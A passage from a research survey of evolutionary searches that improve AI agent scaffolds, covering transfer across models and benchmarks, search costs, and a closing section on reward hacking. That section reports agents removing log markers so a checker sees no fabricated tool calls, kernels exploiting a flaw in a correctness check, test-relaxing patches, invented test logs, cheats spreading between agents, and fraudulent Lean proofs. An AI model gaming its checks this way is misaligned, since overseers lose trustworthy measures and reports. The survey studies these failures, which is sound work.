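| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7, 29.9 |

The 26-point lead on GSM8K shows less transfer than it seems to, because MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems. Outside mathematics, the agents kept a clear advantage only on DROP, where they gained about 5 points, compared with 13.6 for an agent evolved on DROP itself. On MMLU, the top agent scored lower than plain chain-of-thought (65.4%), which asks the model to reason before it answers. On GPQA, all three agents scored slightly below the best hand-designed one. The differences on MMLU and GPQA are within the error bars, however.

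Hu and colleagues also moved the three best ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to three other models.

| Model | Best hand-designed agent (%) | Expert committee agent (%) | Hierarchical committee agent (%) | Memory and refinement agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.0 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

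The agent with the committee of experts was the best of the three on GPT-3.5 but the worst on every other model, and on both Claude models it scored below a hand-designed agent. The best agent on the Claude models gives simpler feedback and refines its answer more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging its own answers and so needs elaborate feedback, which stronger models can do without. A search that keeps only its top agent could therefore discard the one that would work best on the next model. The test changed only the model, because it used the same 60 puzzles on which the three agents had been picked.

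### The Darwin Gödel Machine's large jumps

Zhang and colleagues tested their evolved scaffolds with new models and on new benchmarks. In the last two rows, the starting scores match those of the model normally used for each benchmark, so the model apparently changed along with the tasks.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
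| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold on SWE-bench that raised the model's score by 30 points. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points. On Polyglot, it did nearly as well as a scaffold evolved on that benchmark, which scored 30.7%. In another run, the search used only Python tasks from Polyglot, and the resulting agent did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

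The remaining results are weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite the two Claude results on Polyglot as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are each about three tasks out of 225. Two scores of this size can easily differ by four points by chance. The move from Polyglot to SWE-bench gained nine tasks out of 200, which could also be mostly chance.

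Much of the largest jump is due to the limits of the starting agent, which could only overwrite whole files. It scored slightly lower with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting the newer model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists mini-SWE-agent, a hand-written scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model a shell but no editor, at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because that score covers all 500 tasks, while the evolved agent's 59.5% covers 200 tasks from three projects. But it suggests that replacing the starting agent with a simple one that worked would have produced about 34 of the 40.5 points.

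The Polyglot results partly fit this explanation. Most Polyglot solutions are a single short file, so overwriting it does little harm, and the Claude models gained almost nothing from a better scaffold. But o3-mini's score doubled on the same tasks, so the starting agent must have suited that model badly in some other way. Repairing a bad scaffold can help many models, but the resulting gains are a poor guide to how much evolution would improve a good scaffold.

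### The Huxley-Gödel Machine on unseen tasks

Wang, Piękos and colleagues evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They excluded the 93 tasks that appear in both sets. On the remaining 207, with GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the evolved agent 40.1%. The evolved agent had gained 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search and gained 5.3 points here, so about two thirds of that gain carried over to new tasks of the same kind.

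Wang, Piękos and colleagues also compared their agent with SWE-agent, a leading human design. With the same model, SWE-agent solved 39.6% of tasks and the evolved agent solved one task more. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8%, again one task more than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They describe this as human-level agent design, which seems fair for this benchmark, and as evidence that the scaffold transfers to a stronger model. But they did not report the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of the 48.8% came from the scaffold. The same problem affects their result on the newer SWE-bench-Live Lite, where the agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini and the previous leader scored 24.7%.

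### Moving scaffolds between current models

Several newer studies do report both scores. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) and *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved scaffolds with GPT-5.4, and *AutoSaddler* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6. *SelfSearch* (2026) ran searches with GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and took two agents from each. All four studies then kept the scaffolds fixed and changed the model.

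| Study | New model | Starting scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| *SelfSearch* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7 | 83.3 and 85.0 |
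| *SelfSearch* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 79.2 and 76.7 |

Every score improved, though some by only a few tasks. The gains tend to be smaller where the starting score was high. The HarnessCompass scaffold added 8.8 points on held-out tasks with GPT-5.4, which started at 51.6%, but only 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each team obtained these results with its own method, and other tests are less favourable. In the AutoSaddler experiment, scaffolds from two competing methods added less on the new model: 1.4 points for GEPA and 0.2 for Meta-Harness. *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for evaluating such searches, swapped scaffolds made by Agentic Harness Engineering among three models. A scaffold evolved with DeepSeek raised GLM's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. One evolved with GPT-5.4 lowered GLM's score by 7.3 points.

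*VERSE* (2026) found that the average effect of ten evolved scaffolds on a new model was close to zero, and offers a plausible reason why the effects differed. Corrections for mistakes that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, still helped after the change, but corrections for one model's habits did not. By this account, the string-replacing editor would remain useful with a new model, while a warning against a particular model's bad habit would not.

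### New benchmarks and strong agents

A scaffold that improves results on one benchmark can lower them on another. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several search methods on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested the resulting scaffolds on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from other projects. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model and started from the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, which scored 73.2%. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for the search but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. Two other methods, Self-Harness and RRSI, each gained 0.3 points.

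Xia and colleagues explain why strong agents are hard to improve with a simple formula for the change in score:

Δ = (1 − p₀) · r − p₀ · q

Here p₀ is the starting success rate, r is the share of failures that the new scaffold fixes, and q is the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose a scaffold fixes 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. An agent that starts at 20% gains 24 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 22. An agent that starts at 80% gains 6 and loses 8, so the same scaffold makes it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine could still improve when edits broke some successes, because its first agent had few successes to lose.

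On DeepSWE, the Meta-Harness scaffold turned failure into success in 12.7% of runs and success into failure in 16.8%. Some of these changes would occur even with an unchanged scaffold, since the model's answers vary. Xia and colleagues propose a method intended to cause fewer new failures. It adds guidance only in certain situations, and has the agent check its work against the task's requirements instead of prescribing a correction. The resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, a gain of 3.2 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8. The method also gained between 1.1 and 7.9 points in all 11 other combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, which is more convincing than any single result. When they replaced the checks with fixed corrections, the score dropped to 65.5%, well below the starting scaffold.

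*Harmony Harness* (2026) takes a related approach to secure programming. It stores general improvements separately from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones to a new benchmark. The transferred improvements raised the share of working and secure programs from 42.9% to 57.1% on one benchmark and from 46.7% to 70.0% on another, while Meta-Harness scaffolds fell below the starting score on both. The percentages are consistent with sets of only about 30 tasks. *SkillOpt* (2026), which evolves written advice, reports no case where moving the advice to another model, scaffold or benchmark lowered the score. Gains can therefore carry over, but they do not do so reliably when a search rewards only the score on its own tasks.

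### How much scaffolds still add

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold has mattered less with newer models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published scores from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scores 76.8% and OpenHands, a much larger system, scores 77.6%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in matched comparisons, where OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

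Part of this convergence may come from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that had not memorized tasks or solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Every leading model that OpenAI tested had memorized at least some tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2, for example, exactly reproduced the human fix for one Django issue when given a fragment of the issue. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro.

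SWE-bench Verified can still show that a scaffold helps a weaker model, whose score is far from the ceiling. It is poorly suited to comparing scaffolds on the best models, because they leave few valid tasks unsolved and may have memorized some of the answers.

Scaffolds' scores also converge on SWE-bench Pro as models get stronger, and the ceiling cannot fully explain this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full-featured scaffold, on 300 of the benchmark's tasks. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two scaffolds scored 33.7% and 34.3%, far below the ceiling. The trend was less regular among the DeepSeek models, where OpenCode helped the mid-strength models most. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ in normal use.

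Larger tasks show the opposite pattern. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu, Zhang and colleagues then added single components to mini-SWE-agent. File-editing tools raised the score by 3.5 to 4.6 points, and helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 4.5 to 5.9. Compressing the conversation history lowered the score by 3.9 to 4.9 points, apparently because it removed details the agent needed later.

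Minimal scaffolds now score well even on harder benchmarks. Xia and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra at 74.0% on DeepSWE with mini-SWE-agent and at 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus 2, another lightweight scaffold. They also tested three models, each in both a minimal scaffold and its developer's own scaffold.

| Model | DeepSWE, minimal (%) | DeepSWE, developer's own (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, minimal (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, developer's own (%) |
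|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 89.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 | 60.2 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

For all three models, the developers' scaffolds did worse than the minimal one on DeepSWE and better on Terminal-Bench. A scaffold can still raise or lower a score by several points, depending on the task. It can also change how many tokens a solution takes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in a scaffold with structured editing tools.

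Evolution can apparently still improve a minimal scaffold on a strong model, though only by a few points. The method of Xia and colleagues ran its search only on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it still raised Terminus 2 from 84.3% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and mini-SWE-agent by 3.2 points on DeepSWE.

There is reason to expect some of the advantage to last. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to perform every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure by itself. A scaffold that calls the model once per step can then solve problems the model cannot solve alone. The experiments used small models trained on puzzles, so they show that such a gap can exist but not how large it is for current models.

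A scaffold can also answer some questions itself, using ordinary code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for a weaker model, and the best scaffold raised the weaker model's accuracy from about 49% to 91%. Accuracy was higher when code answered more of the questions. Such code does not depend on how a particular model behaves, so it should still work with a different model, but it adds little once the new model can answer the same questions without it.

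## Cost and time per generation

A gain of a few points is worth pursuing only if the search is cheap enough. Most of the money usually goes to testing variants, because each one needs dozens or hundreds of attempts at benchmark tasks. Making a variant takes only one rewritten prompt or one round of code editing.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, from September 2026, gives the clearest breakdown. It describes SIFT, a search built on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. Making one new agent with GPT-5 mini cost $0.12 and took 0.19 hours of processor time. Testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours, which is 50 times as much money and about 14 times as much processor time.

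### What the Darwin Gödel Machine spent

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced 80 children in about two weeks for about $22,000, or roughly $275 per child and a new child every four hours. The system worked on two children at a time, so each took about eight hours to make and test before it could become a parent. The best agent inherited six changes, so its lineage gained one every two or three days.

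Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $350, or nearly $6 per task. The two comparison runs, one with a frozen improver and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. The frozen run produced 80 children, of which about 26 could still edit code. Testing those 26 on 60 tasks each would have cost about $9,100, leaving less than $1,000 for making all 80 children and for everything else. These are round numbers, and broken agents probably stop early and cost little to test, but testing clearly took most of the money.

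On Polyglot, the same number of tasks with o3-mini cost only $5, which probably explains why Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and the SWE-bench search once. Polyglot is also an exception to the rule that testing accounts for most of the cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the edits, and one edit to an agent takes about as much work as one SWE-bench task, so making a child may have cost as much as testing it.

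### Promptbreeder and ADAS

Promptbreeder's compute use is easiest to measure in model calls. With Fernando and colleagues' settings, testing one unit's fitness takes 200 calls, two for each of 100 questions. A generation of 50 units therefore takes about 10,000 calls, and a run of 20 to 30 generations takes 200,000 to 300,000. If the system keeps old scores and tests only the 25 new units in each generation, the total is about half that. Mutation adds only a few dozen calls per generation.

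The questions don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough capacity could run them all at once and finish a generation in minutes. A coding agent cannot run the steps of a single task in parallel, because it needs the result of one step before it can choose the next.

In ADAS, Hu and colleagues spent about $500 per run on the ARC puzzles and about $300 per run on each of the other benchmarks. Most of this paid for GPT-3.5 to run the new agents, not for the meta agent that designed them. Part of the ARC cost was for reporting results, because three quarters of the attempts were on test puzzles that the search did not need. These figures exclude the cost of using the finished agents, which determines whether a search pays for itself.

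The table compares the published totals. SIFT's two runs used different models to solve the tasks.

| Search | New variants | Cost of run | Cost per variant | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | $22,000 | $275 | 2 weeks |
| Same, frozen improver | 80 | $10,000 | $125 | – |
| ADAS, ARC | 25 | $500 | $20 | – |
| ADAS, other benchmarks | 30 | $300 | $10 | – |
| SIFT, Polyglot, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | $34 | $1.14 | 6.7 hours |
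| SIFT, Polyglot, o3-mini | 20 | $87 | $4.34 | 2.1 hours |

SIFT's low totals are not comparable with the $22,000, which paid for SWE-bench tests. At $5 per 60 tasks, testing all 80 children of a Darwin Gödel Machine run on Polyglot would have cost at most about $400. The paper gives two sets of figures for SIFT with o3-mini. The set in its text is for a search of up to 30 steps that cost $150 and took just under five hours.

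### Testing in stages

The simplest way to cut costs is to stop testing bad agents early, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its staged tests. Without the stages, testing the SWE-bench run's 41 or so working child agents on all 200 tasks would have cost about $48,000, more than twice what the whole run cost.

A short first test can also reject good agents. On Polyglot, a child had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks, or at least five, to go on to the 50-task test. If those 10 tasks were typical, an agent as good as the search's eventual winner, with a true solve rate of 38%, would have passed only about one time in three. Most such agents would therefore never have been run on the longer test.

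### Less waiting in the Huxley-Gödel Machine

When Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared three systems on a budget of 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reserved the least processor time on both benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench (CPU-hours) | Polyglot (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | did not finish | 572 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 517 | 347 |

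Since the number of tests was the same, much of the time saved probably came from less waiting. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates a batch of child agents and tests them all before starting the next batch, so a processor that finishes early may sit idle. The Huxley-Gödel Machine immediately gives each free processor a new job, either testing an existing agent on one task or making one modification. This shortens the search but barely reduces the cost of model calls.

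Testing one task at a time also lets the system drop an agent that fails its first nine tasks, but it biases early results because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang, Piękos and colleagues saw many agents solve their first ten tasks and then do much worse. The effect had almost disappeared by 50 tests. SIFT's designers similarly argue that an agent can look good because it happened to draw easy tasks, and they give every agent the same 50 tasks.

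### A judge that reads the code

Before a new agent's test is finished, SIFT uses a language model to compare the agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents and pick the better one of each pair. Each comparison using GPT-5.4 takes about 15 seconds and costs about 4 cents. A full round costs 44 cents, compared with $6 for the test.

SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking:

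P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the strength of agent i. If one agent has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the judge should prefer the first in three out of four comparisons. SIFT fits the strengths to all the verdicts so far and favours parents that rank high both with the judge and on the benchmark. It can make children from a promising agent before that agent's test is finished, using the score of the agent's own parent until then.

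With the same Qwen models as in the Polyglot column above, SIFT reached 31.1% on the full benchmark using 224 CPU-hours, slightly above the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%. SIFT may have run more tests, since 30 agents with 50 tasks each would make 1,500, nearly twice the Huxley-Gödel Machine's budget. Over five runs, most of the speedup came from making and testing agents in parallel, and a smaller part came from the judge.

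The judge may be more valuable for choosing the final agent. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged only 28.1% over three runs of the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge ranked first had solved 18 of 50 and averaged 36.7%. The judge had flagged that the top scorer's main new feature, a program for checking its own work, was off by default and probably did nothing. This result comes from a single search, and the judge was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks. A weaker judge, GPT-5, ranked the whole archive about as well but was no better than chance at ordering the five agents it ranked highest.

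As a judge, Qwen3-Coder-480B was more accurate when it read the complete files instead of only the changes that led to each agent. The rank correlation between its verdicts and the agents' Polyglot scores rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and each comparison cost about a third of a cent more.

### Scoring an edit before it runs

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, from October 2026, replaces the judge with a formula. In each step, the model proposes eight edits. The formula predicts how well each edited agent would do, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. The search then builds and tests only the edit with the highest prediction.

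To fit the formula, each run first makes 96 trial edits and tests each one four times on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 6,144 tests. On Polyglot, that is about two thirds of the run's 9,280 tests. The formula predicts the measured scores only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34.

The researchers gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection method the same number of tests, so the experiment measures whether the formula finds better agents with equal testing. The formula did slightly better in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Its clearest lead was 2.7 points, on Polyglot with GPT-4o. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, its lead with GPT-4o was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

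The method would save tests overall only if several searches used the same formula. After the learning phase, the 24 search steps on Polyglot needed only 1,536 tests, while the rival method used 9,216 for its 144 children. But every run in the experiment learned its own formula, so it is unknown whether a formula learned in one search would work in another.

ELITE reduces testing the most, since it searches without any benchmark scores. If its near-tie with the Darwin Gödel Machine holds up in other settings, much of the testing described here was unnecessary for finding good agents, though the final agent would still need testing.

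### Falling prices

These costs go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Applying that rate to the Darwin Gödel Machine's figures from 2025 gives the following costs.

| Item | 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
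| Full SWE-bench run | $22,000 | $1,700 | $130 |
| One child | $275 | $21 | $1.60 |
| One 60-task test | $350 | $27 | $2 |

Within two years, a hobbyist could afford a search that once required a laboratory's funding, assuming that the new search only has to match the old scores and that the cost of coding agents follows the average trend. Nobody can repeat the original run exactly, because Anthropic has since retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it used.

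Inference prices fall at very different rates on different tests. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports yearly declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of only about 3-fold a year for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At that rate, the $22,000 search would cost about $7,000 after one year. For Polyglot itself, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives a halving time between 1.0 and 2.4 months. Even the slower figure means a fall of about 30-fold per year, but the data cover a short period and the estimate depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted.

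Wang, Piękos and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three systems. If that includes their large run of 8,000 tests, the money covered about 12,000 tests at roughly 40 cents each. Many of these were cheap Polyglot tasks, but the starting agent with GPT-5 mini solved 40.0% of the SWE-bench subset, twice the share that the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved at nearly $6 per task.

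### Costs that do not fall

Tests take just as long to run when model calls get cheaper. After an agent edits a project, the computer has to install, compile and run the code, and the agent often has to wait for the result before its next step. Wang, Piękos and colleagues allowed each agent one hour per task in their comparison and five hours in the large run, so as not to eliminate good agents that work slowly. More machines allow more tests at once, but a lineage still has to go through its generations one after another. If each child takes an hour to make and an hour to test, a lineage can go through at most 12 generations in a day.

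The number of tests needed does not fall with the price, and it rises as gains get smaller. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many tests. The first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine left room for a gain of 30 points, but a search that starts from a good scaffold may need to detect a gain of three. Doing so with the same certainty takes about 100 times as many tests, which would offset the savings from nearly two years of falling prices.

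The price of using the newest model has not fallen along with the price of reaching a fixed score. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because the leading models are larger. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier adds that reasoning models tend to score higher the more one spends on running them. Using search to improve the best available agent therefore means paying current prices for every test, and the tests are getting longer as researchers move to harder benchmarks.

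## When the search games its own evaluation

A search that builds new candidates from high-scoring ones keeps any change that raises the score, including one that interferes with the scoring. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour in coding agents, defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Reward hacking is also called objective hacking or evaluation gaming.

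### Gaming, overfitting and honest error

Suppose an agent has to repair a date function that fails in leap years, and the tests cover only 2024 and 2028. The agent games the evaluation if it hard-codes the expected answers for those two years and leaves the fault in place. If it instead treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, forgetting that 1900 was not one, it has made an honest error.

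Overfitting differs from gaming because the improvement on the search tasks is real. The designer of a scaffold overfitted to Django's code would still count its Django repairs as successes, but not the two memorized answers. Chance can also inflate a score, but a lucky score tends to fall on retesting, whereas a gamed score stays high.

A search can game its evaluation without any model intending it. Selection would favor a random edit that happened to disable a check as much as a deliberate one. NIST, the US standards institute, wants scoring functions to capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion. The two leap-year tests fail as a scorer because they check too little. A scorer can also fail because the agent can change it.

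### The removed markers

The best-documented case in an evolved agent comes from a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment that was separate from the benchmark runs. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it invented a Django test run in which all six tests passed in 0.001 seconds, and said that such speed was to be expected. The invented output stayed in the conversation, so the agent later treated its patch as tested.

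This looks more like an unintentional error, although Sakana AI describes it as reward hacking. SWE-bench grades each patch by running hidden tests, so an invented log earns no points and may make the agent fail the task.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a search to fix the problem. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and could then earn a second if the model used tools in all its calls.

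To detect made-up tool runs, the researchers had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own plain text, so the checking code searched that text for them.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Node 96 averaged 1.67 points per task, or five of the six points available. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this progress made without gaming the evaluation. That seems right, because a deleted result can no longer mislead the agent. But the model may keep inventing results, and a filter that deletes them could also delete the markers the checker looks for.

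Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them unchanged. Its new code recorded each tool call in a different format, and a comment in the code presented this as a structural change. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy and the checker found nothing, but the agent could still invent results.

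Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could read these functions, but they give no counts. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the code that wrote the markers was in files the agent could edit, and only an instruction protected it.

Zhang and colleagues report no such case in the main benchmark runs, and they found no harmful or malicious behaviour there. This is probably in part because the score came from tests outside the agent's code, so an edit to the scaffold could not switch them off.

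### Evolved programs that fooled their tests

Sakana AI had already run into this problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. That system evolves kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard software. An outside reader then tested some of the kernels and found that the evaluation was flawed.

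*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a correction in which the company acknowledged that some kernels had avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the test code. The article adds that outside analysts could not verify the claimed speedups. A kernel that skips part of its work runs faster, so once the correctness check fails, selection for speed favours broken kernels.

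*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of *SpecBench* (2026), measures how often agents improve only the visible score. The agents repeatedly optimized code against public evaluations, while the researchers kept a separate set of realistic evaluations. On KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks, 73.8% of optimizations raised the public score without a real gain. On ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization problems from programming contests, the share was 46.8%. The paper also reports that the rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

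These percentages are best read as upper limits on gaming, because they also include overfitting. Even without gaming, a kernel tuned to run fast by itself may be no faster inside a larger program. The rise with more steps is still a concern for evolutionary searches, which often run for a hundred iterations or more.

Two cases from 2026 involve edits to the scoring code. In SIFT, a search that uses a language model to compare agents' code, the diagnosis model occasionally proposed patches that relaxed the tests, for example by extending time limits or allowing more retries. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* reports that SIFT's designers blocked these patches and that none reached the final experiments. A longer time limit would have raised the scores of the edited agent and all its descendants without improving their programming ability.

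*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search that evolves the code of agents that do machine learning research. In one task, a faulty scoring script crashed on every test case if any one of them failed. The run's final agent contained a small patch that prevented this.

Srikanth and colleagues note that the search repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the patch presumably also raised the agent's score, and an agent that can repair its scorer could probably make it more lenient too. The patch differs from a longer time limit mainly in that the designers would have wanted it.

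### Whether gaming is inherited

An agent's descendants inherit any gaming written into its files. Node 114's children would have no markers and a perfect score unless a later edit restored the markers. Descendants do not inherit a memorized answer in the solution to one task. Selection cannot change the frozen model's tendency to cheat, but it can favour prompts that bring out or suppress that tendency.

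AIDE² offers direct evidence about a lineage of agents. The agents see only a public score while they work on a task, but the search selects agents by a private score on held-out data, so gaming the public score gives an agent no advantage in selection.

After the run, Srikanth and colleagues tested three agents from the lineage on kernel writing, which had played no part in the search. Each agent optimized the speed of kernels run in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. For the starting agent, they classed 55% of 38 kernel-program combinations as reward hacking. The rate was 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for a research agent that people had developed over two years.

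The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine combinations, so chance may explain part of it. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the change. One possible cause is a fixed reminder in the final agent's prompts that it will be scored on data it cannot see.

Gaming became rarer in this lineage under selection on private scores, but in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* it became more common as agents optimized a visible score. The studies differ too much to compare directly, since one tested evolved agents on new tasks and the other followed programs during optimization. Still, we would expect both results if selection preserves gaming only when it raises the score used for selection.

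Agents can also learn to game an evaluation from one another without inheriting any files. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete.

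Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

In these experiments, agents copied one another but did not reproduce, so there was no selection over generations. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The closest thing to inheritance was a handover, in which a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, so little of the habit passed through the notes.

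Cheating also faded in the largest experiment, which placed agents in networks of 256. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

An evolutionary search may keep a bad example in the model's context for longer. The meta agent in ADAS reads the code and score of every agent in the archive, so a high score beside a gamed design could plausibly act like Vaid's "accepted" label and lead to repeated gaming. Vaid did not test this.

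Something similar happened in a DeepMind experiment with a group of agents writing mathematical proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent discovered that it could turn an unproved conjecture into a trivial truth by redefining the theorem's symbols. The agent saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that searched the library for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The trick again spread by copying rather than evolution, but the shared library and lasting memory partly served as an archive.

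### How often current models cheat

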